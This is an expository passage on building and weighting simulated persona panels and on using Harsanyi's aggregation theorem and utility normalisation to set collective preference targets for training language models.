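Choosing Z over Y raises each Group 2 persona's utility by 70 points and lowers the other personas' utility by 18.1 points on average. If g is Group 2's share of the panel, mean utility picks Z when 70g > 18.1(1 − g), or when g is above about 20.5%. Pairwise majority ignores the size of these gains and losses, so Z wins only if more than half the panel prefers it.

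If the true share is 35% and the panel's share is ten points too high or too low, four of the six rules keep the same winner. Plurality switches from X to Z at 45%, and the Nash product switches from Z to Y at 25%. Leaving out a group can distort the result more. Without Group 3, the two remaining groups have 40 and 35 personas, and X beats both rivals in pairwise votes, although Y beat both on the full panel.

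### How survey researchers build a panel

A sampling frame is the list from which researchers draw a sample, such as a register of addresses. Anyone missing from the frame can't be selected, however large the sample is. Researchers can also set quotas for how many respondents of each kind they recruit. The Program for Public Consultation, which surveys Americans on policy questions, sets quotas for age, income, education, sex and race or ethnicity. It takes its benchmarks for the adult population from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey.

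Some researchers deliberately sample groups out of proportion to their share of the population. A Johns Hopkins survey of the Baltimore area drew 6,000 addresses from the city and 4,000 from Baltimore County, although the county has more residents. Oversampling yields enough answers to describe a smaller group separately, but an unweighted average would then give city residents too much influence on any figure for the whole area.

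Post-stratification weights correct for a panel whose makeup differs from the population's. The method divides the population into cells, such as women over 60 with a degree, and gives each panel member a weight equal to their cell's share of the population divided by its share of the panel. Suppose rural residents make up half the population but only 20 of a panel's 100 members. Each of those 20 gets a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each of the other 80 gets 0.5/0.8 = 0.625.

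Weighting costs precision, because a few heavily weighted respondents then determine much of the result. The statistician Leslie Kish expressed the cost as an effective sample size:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Here w is each respondent's weight. In the rural example the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 156.25, so the effective sample size is 10,000/156.25 = 64. The weighted panel of 100 is about as precise as an unweighted random sample of 64.

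Post-stratification requires the population share of every cell, but researchers often know only the totals for each characteristic. Raking adjusts the weights to one total at a time and repeats until the panel matches all of them. For example, a panel might have 40 urban Democrats, 10 rural Democrats, 20 urban Republicans and 30 rural Republicans, while the population splits evenly both by party and by place. The panel is 60% urban, so raking first multiplies urban weights by 50/60 and rural weights by 50/40. This lowers the Democrats' share to 45.8%, so the next step multiplies their weights by 50/45.8 and the Republicans' by 50/54.2. The urban share is now 51.7%, and further rounds bring it to 50%. The survey organisation NORC balances its data to Census Bureau figures for five characteristics (sex, age, education, race or ethnicity, and region).

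Raking corrects the totals but keeps the sample's association between characteristics. In the example, the odds that an urban member is a Democrat are six times the odds for a rural member, both before and after raking.

A developer who generates personas rarely needs weights, because they can easily generate more and fill each group in the right proportion from the start. Weights matter more when the number of personas is fixed, as with the 200 that Aouad and colleagues built from interviews with real people.

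### The profiles in the simulated assembly

Mazeika and colleagues took their profiles from the 2023 American Community Survey. Each profile listed a person's age, gender, ethnicity, occupation, household income, marital status and state. The survey doesn't cover politics, so they assigned each person a party at random, with equal odds of Democrat or Republican. They write that using real census profiles makes the assembly demographically representative of the US population.

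That claim depends on details the researchers do not report. The survey covers residents of all ages, and children are a little over a fifth of Americans. The researchers mention no minimum age. If they set none, about three quarters of their six-persona panels included at least one child with a party affiliation. The Census Bureau also samples some places more heavily than others, so survey records carry weights. The researchers do not say whether they used them. Ignoring the weights would probably distort the panel much less than including children.

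The lack of independents on the panel is a larger problem. In Gallup's polling for 2025, 45% of American adults called themselves independents, 27% Democrats and 27% Republicans. The panel's even split between the two parties is therefore about right, but a panel of six drawn in Gallup's proportions would include at least one independent 97% of the time. Most independents lean towards a party when an interviewer presses them, which is one argument for leaving them out, but about one adult in ten leans towards neither, and independents who do lean may hold milder views than people who identify with a party. If independents resemble Group 3 in the carbon tax example, leaving them out could change the winner of a majority vote.

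The draw also ignores everything else in the profile. A retired rancher in Wyoming and a young Black graduate in Maryland each have a 50% chance of being a Democrat. This may not change the panel's average if each characteristic affects opinion separately. If being a Democrat adds 30 points to support for a carbon tax and living in a city adds 10, the average depends only on how many Democrats and city residents the panel has, whether or not they are the same people. The average is wrong when characteristics interact, for example if party strongly affects graduates' opinions but hardly affects anyone else's. Raking cannot fix this, because it preserves the sample's association between party and the other characteristics, and here there is none. A better method would draw each persona's party from a survey that records party alongside state, age and ethnicity.

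In the prompt, Mazeika and colleagues also instruct Democratic personas not to assume far-left ideologies and Republican personas not to assume moderate ones. This pulls Democrats towards the centre and keeps Republicans away from it, so it should move the panel's average to the right. The researchers give no reason for treating the parties differently, but they may have wanted to offset language models' known tendency to produce left-leaning personas. This could make the panel more accurate, but only a comparison with real Democrats and Republicans could establish that, and they report none. The size of the shift is therefore unknown, and the shift affects the target under any aggregation rule.

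### What can six personas resolve?

Even with a perfect sampling frame, a panel of six has a large sampling error. The table gives the chance that most of six randomly drawn personas favour the outcome the simulated population prefers, the chance that they split evenly, and the chance that most favour the other outcome.

| True share preferring the outcome | Majority right | Tied | Majority wrong |
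|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 44% | 30% | 26% |
| 60% | 54% | 28% | 18% |
| 70% | 74% | 19% | 7% |
| 80% | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| 90% | 98% | 1% | less than 1% |

When 60% of the population prefers an option, a panel of six personas has a majority for it only slightly more than half the time. Matching the population's majority 95% of the time takes about 65 personas, or about 270 if the share is 55%.

Drawing party at random adds to this error. All six personas belong to the same party in one panel out of 32, or roughly 400 of the 12,746 questions. A quota of three Democrats and three Republicans would have prevented this without adding personas. Suppose 90% of Democratic personas and 30% of Republican personas favour an outcome, so that the true share is 60%. The standard deviation of the panel's share is 20 points with random draws and 16 points with the quota, about the same as for a randomly drawn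 panel of nearly ten.

Some of this noise cancels in training because a single network is fit to all the votes, and the average outcome appears in about 68 questions and so receives about 410 votes. The soft labels also help, since a 4–2 vote moves the network less than a 6–0 vote.

Sampling error also limits the test score. A model that knew the true share on every question would still disagree with some six-persona majorities, because those majorities are partly chance. If 60% of the simulated population favoured one side, the model would match the majority on 75% of questions without a tie, and at 70% it would match on 91%. The edited model matched the majority on 90.6% of test questions, so the simulated population probably favoured one side by about two to one or more on most of them.

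Real-world exercises usually collect more votes per question. When the AI developer Anthropic asked members of the public what principles should govern a language model, participants cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements, or about 34 per statement. Each participant also voted on about 34 statements, and these overlapping votes let the voting software identify two groups with different opinions. A design that draws six new personas for every question can't identify such groups because its votes don't overlap.

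Small panels can also produce striking patterns by chance. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged chatbot answers to 107 prompts. Three participants rated three answers to each prompt and could accept any number of them. On 79% of prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more raters. *Hidden Consensus* correctly argues that choosing a single winner discards answers that most raters accept. But participants accepted 65% of all answers, and if each rater had accepted each answer independently with that probability, 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The 79% therefore reflects the raters' general willingness to accept answers. It doesn't show that particular answers appealed to particular cultural groups, although the participants' written reasons provide some separate evidence for that.

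### Does a different panel produce a different model?

The most direct evidence comes from *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), in which 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rated chatbot answers to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Everyone judged answers from the same pool, so the researchers could compare groups. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

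The researchers then trained seven small and medium-sized language models on different groups' ratings, using the same number of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings, and the gap between models trained on White and Black raters' ratings was similar. Models trained on women's ratings were 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's. Each model learned from only one group, so these are the largest differences that changing the mix of raters could produce. If the effect grows in proportion to a group's share, raising women from 50% to 60% of the raters would reduce toxicity by only about a third of a point.

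Composition mattered less than the rule for combining ratings. Ali and colleagues also trained models on all the raters' toxicity scores, combined in five ways:

| Training data | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | 0.242 |
| Average rating | 0.229 |
| Majority vote | 0.158 |
| One rating, the first rater's | 0.146 |
| Only answers on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. The difference was 8.4 points, more than twice the gap between women's and men's ratings. Keeping every rating also provided more training data, with 5,475 ratings for 1,761 answers. The amount of data probably doesn't explain the advantage over majority vote, since averaging also left one label per answer and did almost as well as keeping every rating. It may explain why full consensus did so badly, because that rule discarded the 85%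 of answers on which raters disagreed.

GPT-4o-mini scored the output for toxicity, and the researchers report 85% agreement between its scores and those of human experts. The experiment shows that the combination rule can matter more than the choice of raters, but it doesn't show which rule represents the raters best, because the scores don't measure how closely the output matched the raters' views.

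The content of simulated citizens' profiles matters as well as the panel's demographic mix. In *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated US presidential elections with 1,000 personas per state. The simplest personas, which contained only census attributes such as age, sex, race and state, came closest to the real vote. In richer versions, a language model added occupation and income, then political affiliation and leisure preferences, and finally a free-form description. The more of the profile the model wrote, the further left the result moved, until the free-form personas gave the Democrats every state in 2024. The 2016 and 2020 simulations drifted the same way. In other tests, the richer personas also preferred an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper, more polluting one, a bias that would carry over to a vote on carbon taxes.

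This makes the random draw of party easier to defend. The draw breaks the link between party and the rest of the profile, but letting a language model choose the party risks a panel that leans heavily to one side.

Weights based on human data have helped modestly in a related setting. In *Teaching Values to Machines*, Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) prompted seven language models to play people for whom one of ten values, such as power or tradition, was most important. They then scored how closely the relationships among the simulated population's values matched those found in human studies, with 100 meaning an identical pattern. Giving all ten personas equal weight produced an average score of 79.4, and weighting them by how common each dominant value is among people raised it to 82.8. The weighted version used the model without any value prompt to represent the 53% of people who have no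 dominant value. The choice of language model mattered more than the weights, with average scores for the seven models ranging from 74.5 to 86.7. The test concerns the structure of values, not opinions on policies, so it is only indirect evidence for utility control.

Other evidence is less encouraging about weights. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, asked 640 Korean personas eight policy questions from national surveys. The personas' answers differed from those of the matching demographic groups by 29 points on average. Reweighting the personas to match the survey's composition barely changed the results.

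Weights only work if the simulated groups differ in the same direction as the real ones. Where the survey found one group more favourable than another, the personas matched the direction in 49 of 110 comparisons and reversed it in 51. On one question, 53% of Koreans aged 60 and over wanted tougher environmental penalties instead of voluntary efforts, compared with 49% of those under 30. Among the personas, the figures were 32% and 39%. Shifting weight from the under-30s to the older group would therefore raise support for penalties slightly on a human panel but lower it among the personas.

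In a second test, Jang and colleagues held the panel's composition fixed. They built 498 personas from the records of real people surveyed in 2017 about whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors, sampling the records to match the real panel's mix of opinion, sex and age. Each profile included party, province and occupation. Among members of the real panel who took a side, 57% wanted to resume. Six language models playing the same 498 people gave figures between 29% and 89%. The models usually identified which groups were more favourable, which suggests that richer profiles including party can help with this. But the average error for a group was still between 10 and 32 points.

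Errors of this size also limit how much a larger panel can help. If the simulation is wrong by 29 points and six personas add a sampling error of 20, the combined error is about 35 points. An unlimited number of personas would reduce the combined error only to 29.

### Should weights follow people, countries or stakes?

Everyone in the assembly of Mazeika and colleagues lived in the United States, but some of the outcomes they studied also concerned other countries, such as a fall in global poverty or Japan granting citizenship to AI systems. For outcomes like these, someone has to decide which countries the panel should represent and how much each should count. The economist John Harsanyi's theorem on averaging utilities does not determine these weights.

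Equal weight per person is the simplest rule, and it gives large countries most of the influence. Equal weight per country protects small ones, but a resident of Tuvalu, which has about 10,000 people, would count for as much as 140,000 Indians. The choice can decide a vote even between two countries of more similar size. Suppose 45% of Americans and 65% of Germans favour an outcome. With about 340 million people in the US and 84 million in Germany, support is 49% under equal weight per person and 55% under equal weight per country.

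In 1946 the mathematician Lionel Penrose proposed weighting each country by the square root of its population, a compromise that gives 52% in the example. He reasoned that a voter's chance of casting the deciding vote in their country falls with the square root of its population, and that square-root weights make up for this. But his argument only works if each country casts all its weight for its majority's side. A panel that averages individual votes has no such blocks, so equal weight per person already gives everyone the same influence, and anyone who wants to protect small countries needs a different argument.

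A third principle is that people should have a say in an outcome in proportion to their stake in it. Under mean utility, a persona that is indifferent between two outcomes adds the same amount to both averages, so it doesn't affect which one ranks higher. If the personas' scales are comparable, mean utility already accounts for stakes, and extra weights for affected people would count their stakes twice. Vote counts don't account for stakes, because a persona with nothing at stake still has to choose one of the outcomes.

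If personas vote, the developer has to decide who is affected by each outcome. This is often contentious. A US carbon tax, for example, affects people in low-lying countries and people not yet born. Each question can also require a different panel, and majorities from different panels may not combine into a single consistent ranking.

### One person, one vote when personas can be copied

Unlike a real electorate, a simulated panel can gain a voter whenever a developer reruns a prompt. Suppose a developer copies each of Group 2's 35 personas once in the carbon tax example. The group then has 70 of 135 votes, or 52%, and a majority prefers the high tax to each alternative. Every rule in the first table except Borda and maximin now picks Z.

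One person, one vote therefore has to apply to the people the personas represent. A developer can fix each group's weight in advance from population data, so that adding copies of its personas only divides that weight further. Seventy Group 2 personas would then share 35% of the total weight, half a percentage point each, and every rule would give the same result as before. Repeated runs are still useful because they reduce the noise in each persona's answers without giving the group more influence.

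Exact copies are easy to detect, but personas with different profiles can also behave like copies. When Jang and colleagues gave personas the original survey questions and asked for a first and second choice, two personas of the same sex, age group, education and region chose the same pair of options 46 to 47% of the time. Two real respondents matched on those characteristics did so 4 to 8% of the time. A panel of 1,000 such personas has far fewer distinct opinions than 1,000 people would, and Kish's formula doesn't account for this because it uses only the weights, not the answers.

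The developer of a simulated panel both chooses the voters and counts their votes, whereas in a real election the register of voters exists before the count and the parties can inspect it. Outsiders can check the panel's result only if the developer publishes the profiles, the weights and the individual answers. They could then also recount the votes with a different panel.

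## Does Harsanyi's theorem justify averaging the panel's utilities?

Mean utility chose the high carbon tax in the earlier example, although 65 of the 100 personas ranked it last. A defender of that result could cite *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (Harsanyi, 1955), which proves that any collective meeting a few plausible conditions must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. If a simulated panel meets those conditions, adding its members' utilities has a justification that no voting rule has. But the proof doesn't establish that the weights should be equal, and personas meet its conditions only partly.

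### The theorem

The theorem concerns lotteries, which are gambles with known probabilities, such as a 30% chance of a high carbon tax and a 70% chance of none. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out axioms for rational preferences among lotteries. The preferences must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy independence and continuity. Independence means that if a chooser prefers one lottery to another, mixing each with a third lottery in the same proportion does not change the preference. Continuity means that if p is better than q, which is better than r, then some mixture of p and r is better than q and another is worse.

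A chooser who satisfies these axioms ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. The choices determine the utilities except for the zero point and the unit, which can be set freely, as they are set differently in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

Harsanyi assumed that every member of a group satisfies the axioms and that the collective ranking satisfies them too. He added one link between the two, called Pareto indifference: if every member is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the collective. Then for every lottery p,

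$$W(p) = a_1U_1(p) + a_2U_2(p) + \dots + a_nU_n(p) + b$$

where W is the collective's expected utility, U₁ to Uₙ are the members' expected utilities, a₁ to aₙ are fixed weights and b is a constant.

These premises allow weights of any sign, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) note in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, considers this an advantage because the collective may then prefer the opposite of what a sociopath wants when everyone else is indifferent. Positive weights require a stronger condition, strict Pareto, under which the collective prefers one lottery to another if some members prefer it and the rest are indifferent.

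### Why the collective has to add

Suppose two towns each want a clinic, and a panel has one persona from each town, who cares only about her own town's clinic. In one lottery, a coin toss decides whether both towns get a clinic or neither does. In another, the toss decides which of the two towns gets one. Each persona has a 50% chance of a clinic either way, so both are indifferent, and the collective must be indifferent as well. Because it ranks lotteries by expected utility,

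$$\tfrac12 W(\text{both}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{neither}) = \tfrac12 W(\text{first}) + \tfrac12 W(\text{second})$$

Setting W(neither) to 0 gives W(both) = W(first) + W(second). Two clinics are worth exactly the sum of what each is worth alone.

The same reasoning ties these values to the personas' own utilities. Suppose the first persona assigns utility 1 to a full clinic and 0 to no clinic, and is indifferent between a mobile clinic for certain and a 40% chance of a full one. Her utility for the mobile clinic is then 0.4. If the second town gets nothing in either case, the second persona is also indifferent, so the collective must be too, and it must value the mobile clinic at 0.4 × W(first). Her utility therefore enters the collective's multiplied by a fixed weight, W(first).

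This argument adapts a proof from Gustafsson and Kowalczyk's *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (2025). It assumes that one persona's result can change while the other's stays the same. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi's 1955 proof relied on a similar assumption without stating it. The assumption fails for a national carbon tax, since everyone lives under the same tax.

A more general proof doesn't need it. By Pareto indifference, two lotteries that give every member the same expected utility must have the same collective utility, so the list of members' expected utilities determines the collective's. Mixing two lotteries in any proportion averages their lists and their collective utilities with the same weights. Collective utility must therefore be a weighted sum of the members' utilities plus a constant.

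A drawback of the general version is that the weights may not be unique. With 373 outcomes, as in Mazeika and colleagues' simulated assembly, any panel of more than 372 personas has several sets of weights that produce the same collective ranking.

Any rule that is not a weighted sum must therefore break one of the premises. Maximin breaks independence if the collective applies it to expected utilities. In the carbon tax example, a coin toss between no tax and a high tax gives the three groups expected utilities of 37.5, 50 and 37.5. Maximin scores each option by its lowest utility, so the coin toss gets 37.5, the low tax 30, a high tax 25 and no tax 0. The collective prefers the coin toss to the low tax, even though it ranks both possible results of the toss below the low tax.

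The collective could instead take the lowest utility in each outcome of the coin toss and average those. This rule would satisfy the expected-utility axioms but violate Pareto indifference. The collective would prefer the toss that gives both towns a clinic or neither to the toss that decides which town gets one, although each persona is indifferent between the two tosses.

The Nash product has a similar defect. It gives the high tax a score of 44.2 and the no-tax option a score of 0, but it gives 44.4 to a lottery with a 90% chance of the high tax and a 10% chance of no tax.

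### Where do the weights come from?

The theorem doesn't tie a group's weight to its size. Weighting the three carbon tax groups by their shares of the panel (40%, 35% and 25%) makes the high tax win. Weights of 70%, 10% and 20% make the low tax win, and weights of 90%, 5% and 5% make no tax win. All three sets of weights satisfy every premise of the theorem. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) make the same point about economists who cite Harsanyi when they average utilities over a population, noting that the theorem's weights need not be related to the population's actual distribution.

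Harsanyi later proposed choosing each person's utility scale so that the weights come out equal. This is always possible, because doubling someone's utilities and halving their weight leaves the weighted sum unchanged. Mongin and Pivato object that no assumption of the theorem justifies this rescaling, and they prefer his earlier view that each observer has a personal set of weights.

Harsanyi's theorem needs a further premise to justify equal weights. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use a principle of impartiality, under which two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of well-being. Combined with the theorem, this lets the same function convert each person's well-being into utility, and the collective utility is the equally weighted sum. The principle assumes that well-being can be compared between people, which requires a common scale. It also implies that everyone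 should take the same attitude to risks with their well-being, a consequence that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk themselves call incredible.

Harsanyi's second argument, the impartial observer theorem, is about what a rational person would prefer if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes. This observer would average everybody's utilities, weighting them equally because the chances are equal. Mongin and Pivato report that critics have most often attacked the assumption of equal chances. Someone who doesn't know who they will be might reasonably assign unequal probabilities, and then the weights would vary from one observer to another.

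### Do the utilities measure welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark accepted the mathematics but denied that it supports utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome has the largest total well-being. Expected-utility numbers describe how someone ranks lotteries. If a person prefers a coin toss between $1,000 and nothing to $500 for certain, then U(1000) − U(500) is larger than U(500) − U(0). This could be because the second $500 would improve the person's life more than the first, or because the person gains equally from each and likes risk.

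Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that the effect of adding utilities depends on how utility relates to well-being. In one outcome, two people each have 5 units of well-being. In another, the first has 10 and the second has none. If utility equals well-being, both outcomes total 10. If utility is the square root of well-being, the equal outcome has the higher total, 4.47 to 3.16. Adding utilities then favours the worse-off, a position philosophers call prioritarianism.

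In the family of rules with the parameter α, adding square roots of well-being gives the same ranking as the rule with α = ½, and adding logarithms gives the same ranking as the Nash product. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a panel should maximise total well-being. If personas are risk-averse about their well-being, it can support a rule that favours people with less. It does establish that the collective's attitude to inequality must match its members' attitude to risk, so a developer who accepts the premises can't choose the two separately.

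Mongin (1994) proved a version of the theorem that covers many possible sets of individual utilities at once, and argued that it answers at least one of Sen's major objections. Mongin and Pivato add that Sen and Weymark show only that expected-utility numbers might fail to measure welfare, not that they do. Further axioms could make the numbers measure welfare, and each such set of axioms needs to be judged on its merits.

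In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves goes further and argues that the dispute is about words. Before decision theory, "well-being" had no precise quantitative meaning, much as "twice the size" of a box could mean twice the side length or twice the volume. Harsanyi's utilities are one reasonable way to make the word precise, so he did not confuse them with some other quantity.

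Greaves's argument seems right about what Harsanyi can be accused of, but it is less useful to a developer. Someone who defines well-being by choices between lotteries still has to decide whether an equal split is better than an unequal one with the same total. The definition makes that decision part of measuring risk attitudes, where it is harder to notice.

### Is a coin toss fairer?

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the assumption that the collective should obey the expected-utility axioms. Suppose there is money for only one clinic, and the collective considers it equally good in either town. Under the axioms, tossing a coin to decide which town gets it is as good as giving it to the first town. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second town a fair chance.

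One reply is to include the fairness of the procedure in the description of the outcome. "The first town gets the clinic after a fair draw" then differs from "the first town gets the clinic because officials favoured it", and the collective can prefer the former without violating any axiom. However, the axioms then exclude less, since redescribing the outcomes can remove almost any apparent violation. Fleurbaey, Gajdos and Zuber develop a formal version in *Social rationality, separability, and equity under uncertainty*, where the value of a final result may depend on the chances people had beforehand and on what might have happened instead.

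Randomness matters for utility control because a model trained on vote shares chooses somewhat at random. When the simulated assembly ties, the model's training target resembles Diamond's coin toss. After a 4–2 vote, the model still has some chance of choosing the minority's option, whereas a collective that maximised expected utility would always pick the better option.

Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove a counterpart to Harsanyi's theorem that fits this kind of target better. They combine people's choice probabilities instead of their utilities. Their Pareto condition requires the collective's probabilities to satisfy any linear inequality that every member's probabilities satisfy. For example, if every member chooses x at least twice as often as y, the collective must too. They prove that a collective meets this condition exactly when its choice probabilities are a weighted average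 of its members'.

In their example, two groups are the same size, and 90% of the first and 30% of the second favour option a over option b. With equal weights, the collective chooses a 60% of the time. This holds even if the second group's feelings are three times as strong, although b would then have the higher mean utility. The result gives training on pairwise shares a justification that doesn't depend on comparing utilities between people. Like Harsanyi's theorem, it doesn't determine the weights. Its condition also applies to every possible menu of lotteries, so a network that matches shares on pairs of outcomes satisfies only part of it.

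### What if people disagree about the facts?

The theorem takes the probabilities of outcomes as given. Real policies don't come with agreed probabilities, and the proof fails when people hold different ones.

Suppose a trial carbon tax will become permanent if emissions fall and be repealed if they don't. One persona values a permanent tax at 1, repeal at −1 and having no trial at 0, and another has the opposite values. The first thinks emissions have an 80% chance of falling, and the second thinks they have a 20% chance. Each expects to gain 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so both want the trial. But whichever result occurs, one gains what the other loses. A collective that weights them equally is therefore indifferent to the trial, whatever probability it assigns to emissions falling, and so violates strict Pareto.

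Other weights don't solve the problem. Mongin and Pivato present a general result that Mongin proved in 1995 using Leonard Savage's version of expected-utility theory, in which each person has their own probabilities. If the collective satisfies Savage's axioms and the Pareto principle, then two people who have different utilities but rank at least one pair of prospects the same way must have identical probabilities. Making one person a dictator would satisfy the axioms but violate strict Pareto.

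Many economists blame the Pareto principle here, since the two personas agree on the trial only because they disagree about what it will do. On this view, people have authority over their own tastes but not over facts, so the collective should use everyone's utilities for final outcomes but a single set of probabilities. Pitis suggests using the probabilities of the agent that does the aggregating. This preserves the weighted sum, but the collective may then reject a policy that everyone supports.

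Pitis proves that a related conflict arises when people discount the future at different rates. In his example, an agent adds up two objectives. Play is worth 0.5 a day, but its value halves with each day's delay. Work is worth 0.3 a day and loses a tenth of its value with each day's delay. Working forever is worth 3.00, but playing today and working from tomorrow is worth 3.20. The agent therefore plays today, faces the same calculation tomorrow, and ends up playing forever, which is worth 1.00. A panel that combines an impatient persona with a patient one could similarly keep postponing a policy whose drawbacks come before its benefits. To avoid this, the collective has to keep track of what it has already done.

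### Should alignment aim at aggregate preferences?

Some AI researchers use Harsanyi's theorem to argue that an AI system serving many people should maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects that aim, even for real people whose preferences we know.

Part of their case concerns what a stated preference means. Suppose a survey asks people whether they would enjoy a chatbot that writes copyrighted stories, and most say yes. Adding up the answers may be a sound way to measure enjoyment, but not to decide whether the chatbot should exist, because the question left out the interests of copyright holders. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think the theorem applies most naturally to preferences about one's own welfare. The simulated assembly's outcomes include both personal ones, such as a kayak for the chooser, and political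 ones, such as a fall in global poverty. If a persona's choices already reflect concern for other people, adding up the personas' choices counts those people's interests more than once.

They also doubt that everyone can rank every pair of outcomes, as the axioms require. A person may find two careers impossible to compare, which differs from finding them equally good. If the careers were equally good, a small pay rise in one would make it the better choice, but someone who can't compare them may remain undecided. A forced choice between "A" and "B" doesn't reveal the difference unless the questioner also tests a small improvement like this.

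Other objections apply to a single powerful system that would run the world according to everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that such planning is computationally intractable and, even if possible, would probably be much less efficient than leaving decisions to many separate systems. They add that building an impartial planner would go against the incentives of every AI developer with a realistic chance of doing so, and would risk concentrating immense power. These objections are much weaker against a chatbot whose recommendations a panel has edited.

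Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace aggregation with negotiated standards for each role an AI system plays. They argue that people can agree more easily on norms for an assistant than on a ranking of all possible consequences, and that where no agreement exists, a developer can ask what the parties would have agreed to. For contested policies such as carbon taxes, a plausible norm is that an assistant should inform users without favouring a side, which requires no collective verdict on the policy.

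But such a norm doesn't remove the model's existing preferences. Slama and colleagues found that models' rankings of entities closely matched their advice about donations, so an assistant that is supposed to be neutral may still lean one way. Editing its preferences is one possible remedy, but that again requires choosing a target. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for this because they distinguish the rule a system uses from the standard we judge it by. Someone could accept total welfare as the standard and still choose a different aggregation rule because the available data are poor.

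### Do personas meet the premises?

The theorem requires utilities that predict choices between lotteries. Mazeika and colleagues tested models by comparing the utility of a lottery with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities, and found that the two were closer in more capable models. Those models answered without citizen profiles, so the result may not hold for a model simulating a citizen.

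The votes in the simulated assembly can't settle the matter, because the personas compared outcomes, not gambles. A fitted random utility model measures how consistently a persona picks one outcome over another, not what risks it would accept. Suppose a persona's fitted utilities are 0 for no tax, 0.5 for a low tax and 1 for a high tax, but it is indifferent between the low tax and an 80% chance of the high tax with no tax otherwise. Its expected utility for the low tax is then 0.8 rather than the fitted 0.5.

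The difference can change which policy has the highest average utility. Suppose a second persona assigns 1 to no tax, 0.4 to a low tax and 0 to a high tax, and the two personas' scales are comparable. With the fitted number, the low tax averages 0.45 and loses to both alternatives, which average 0.5. With the number from the lottery, it averages 0.6 and wins. A developer could check whether each persona's fitted utilities predict its choices between lotteries, but that takes many questions per persona, and the assembly asked most of its personas only one.

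A persona may even fail the test because it accurately reproduces how people choose. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's choices change with the wording of a question, and that people weigh losses more heavily than gains and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. The impartial observer argument partly avoids this problem, because Mongin and Pivato point out that one version of it requires only the observer to satisfy the axioms, as long as the collective ranks outcomes that are certain, not lotteries.

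A model that plays one citizen after another looks rather like such an observer. But the argument also requires the observer to share each person's preferences when taking that person's place. Whether a model does this is an empirical question, and the large errors of Jang and colleagues' Korean personas are evidence against it.

A persona's view of a carbon tax depends partly on what it expects the tax to do. If all personas share the simulating model's expectations, the panel meets the theorem's requirement of common probabilities but misrepresents citizens with other expectations. If each persona has the beliefs typical of its profile, the panel is more realistic, but Mongin's impossibility result applies. Mazeika and colleagues told the model to think in line with each citizen's biases and beliefs, which favours the second approach. A developer who prefers a single set of probabilities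 could describe each outcome's consequences in full, so that personas need fewer beliefs of their own, or ask each persona for its probabilities and replace them with better estimates.

The Pareto principle raises a different problem. We have reason to respect a unanimous preference because the people who hold it have lives that can go better or worse. Unless a persona has interests of its own, its preference matters only as evidence about the citizens it represents. The theorem then applies to those citizens, and the panel's average utility is an estimate of their average. If every persona preferred a high tax but a reliable survey found that most citizens opposed it, the personas' agreement would give the developer no reason to train the model towards the tax.

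## How can the utility scales of different personas be made comparable?

Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up the panel's utilities, but the total depends on the unit of each persona's utility scale. In the carbon tax example, we avoided this problem by assuming that ten points meant the same to every persona. The personas' choices can't confirm that assumption, because they don't determine the zero or the unit of each persona's scale.

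Under mean utility, the zero point of a persona's scale doesn't affect which option wins, but the unit can, even though changing the unit doesn't alter any of the persona's choices. On the original panel, the high tax (Z) has the highest average, ahead of the low tax (Y) and no tax (X). If we multiply the utilities of eight of the 40 Group 1 personas by ten, the low tax wins by 73.4 to 71.75. If we multiply a single Group 1 persona's utilities by 1,000, no tax wins because it is that persona's favourite.

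### Four ways to normalise

Normalising means converting each persona's utilities to a standard scale before averaging. *Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) collects the usual reasons for normalising: the result no longer depends on arbitrary units, each voter has an equal say, and nobody can gain influence by reporting enormous utilities.

Range normalisation sets a persona's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1:

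$$r(o) = \frac{u(o) - u_{\min}}{u_{\max} - u_{\min}}$$

Variance normalisation, or z-scoring, subtracts the persona's average utility from each of its utilities and divides by the standard deviation. Sum normalisation divides each utility by the persona's total, so that they sum to one. Rank normalisation replaces the utilities with evenly spaced scores, from 1 for the best outcome to 0 for the worst, which makes the panel average the same as the Borda score.

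| Normalisation | X | Y | Z | Collective order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 41 | 53.75 | Z, Y, X |
| Range | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.35 | Y, X, Z |
| Variance | −0.06 | 0.41 | −0.35 | Y, X, Z |
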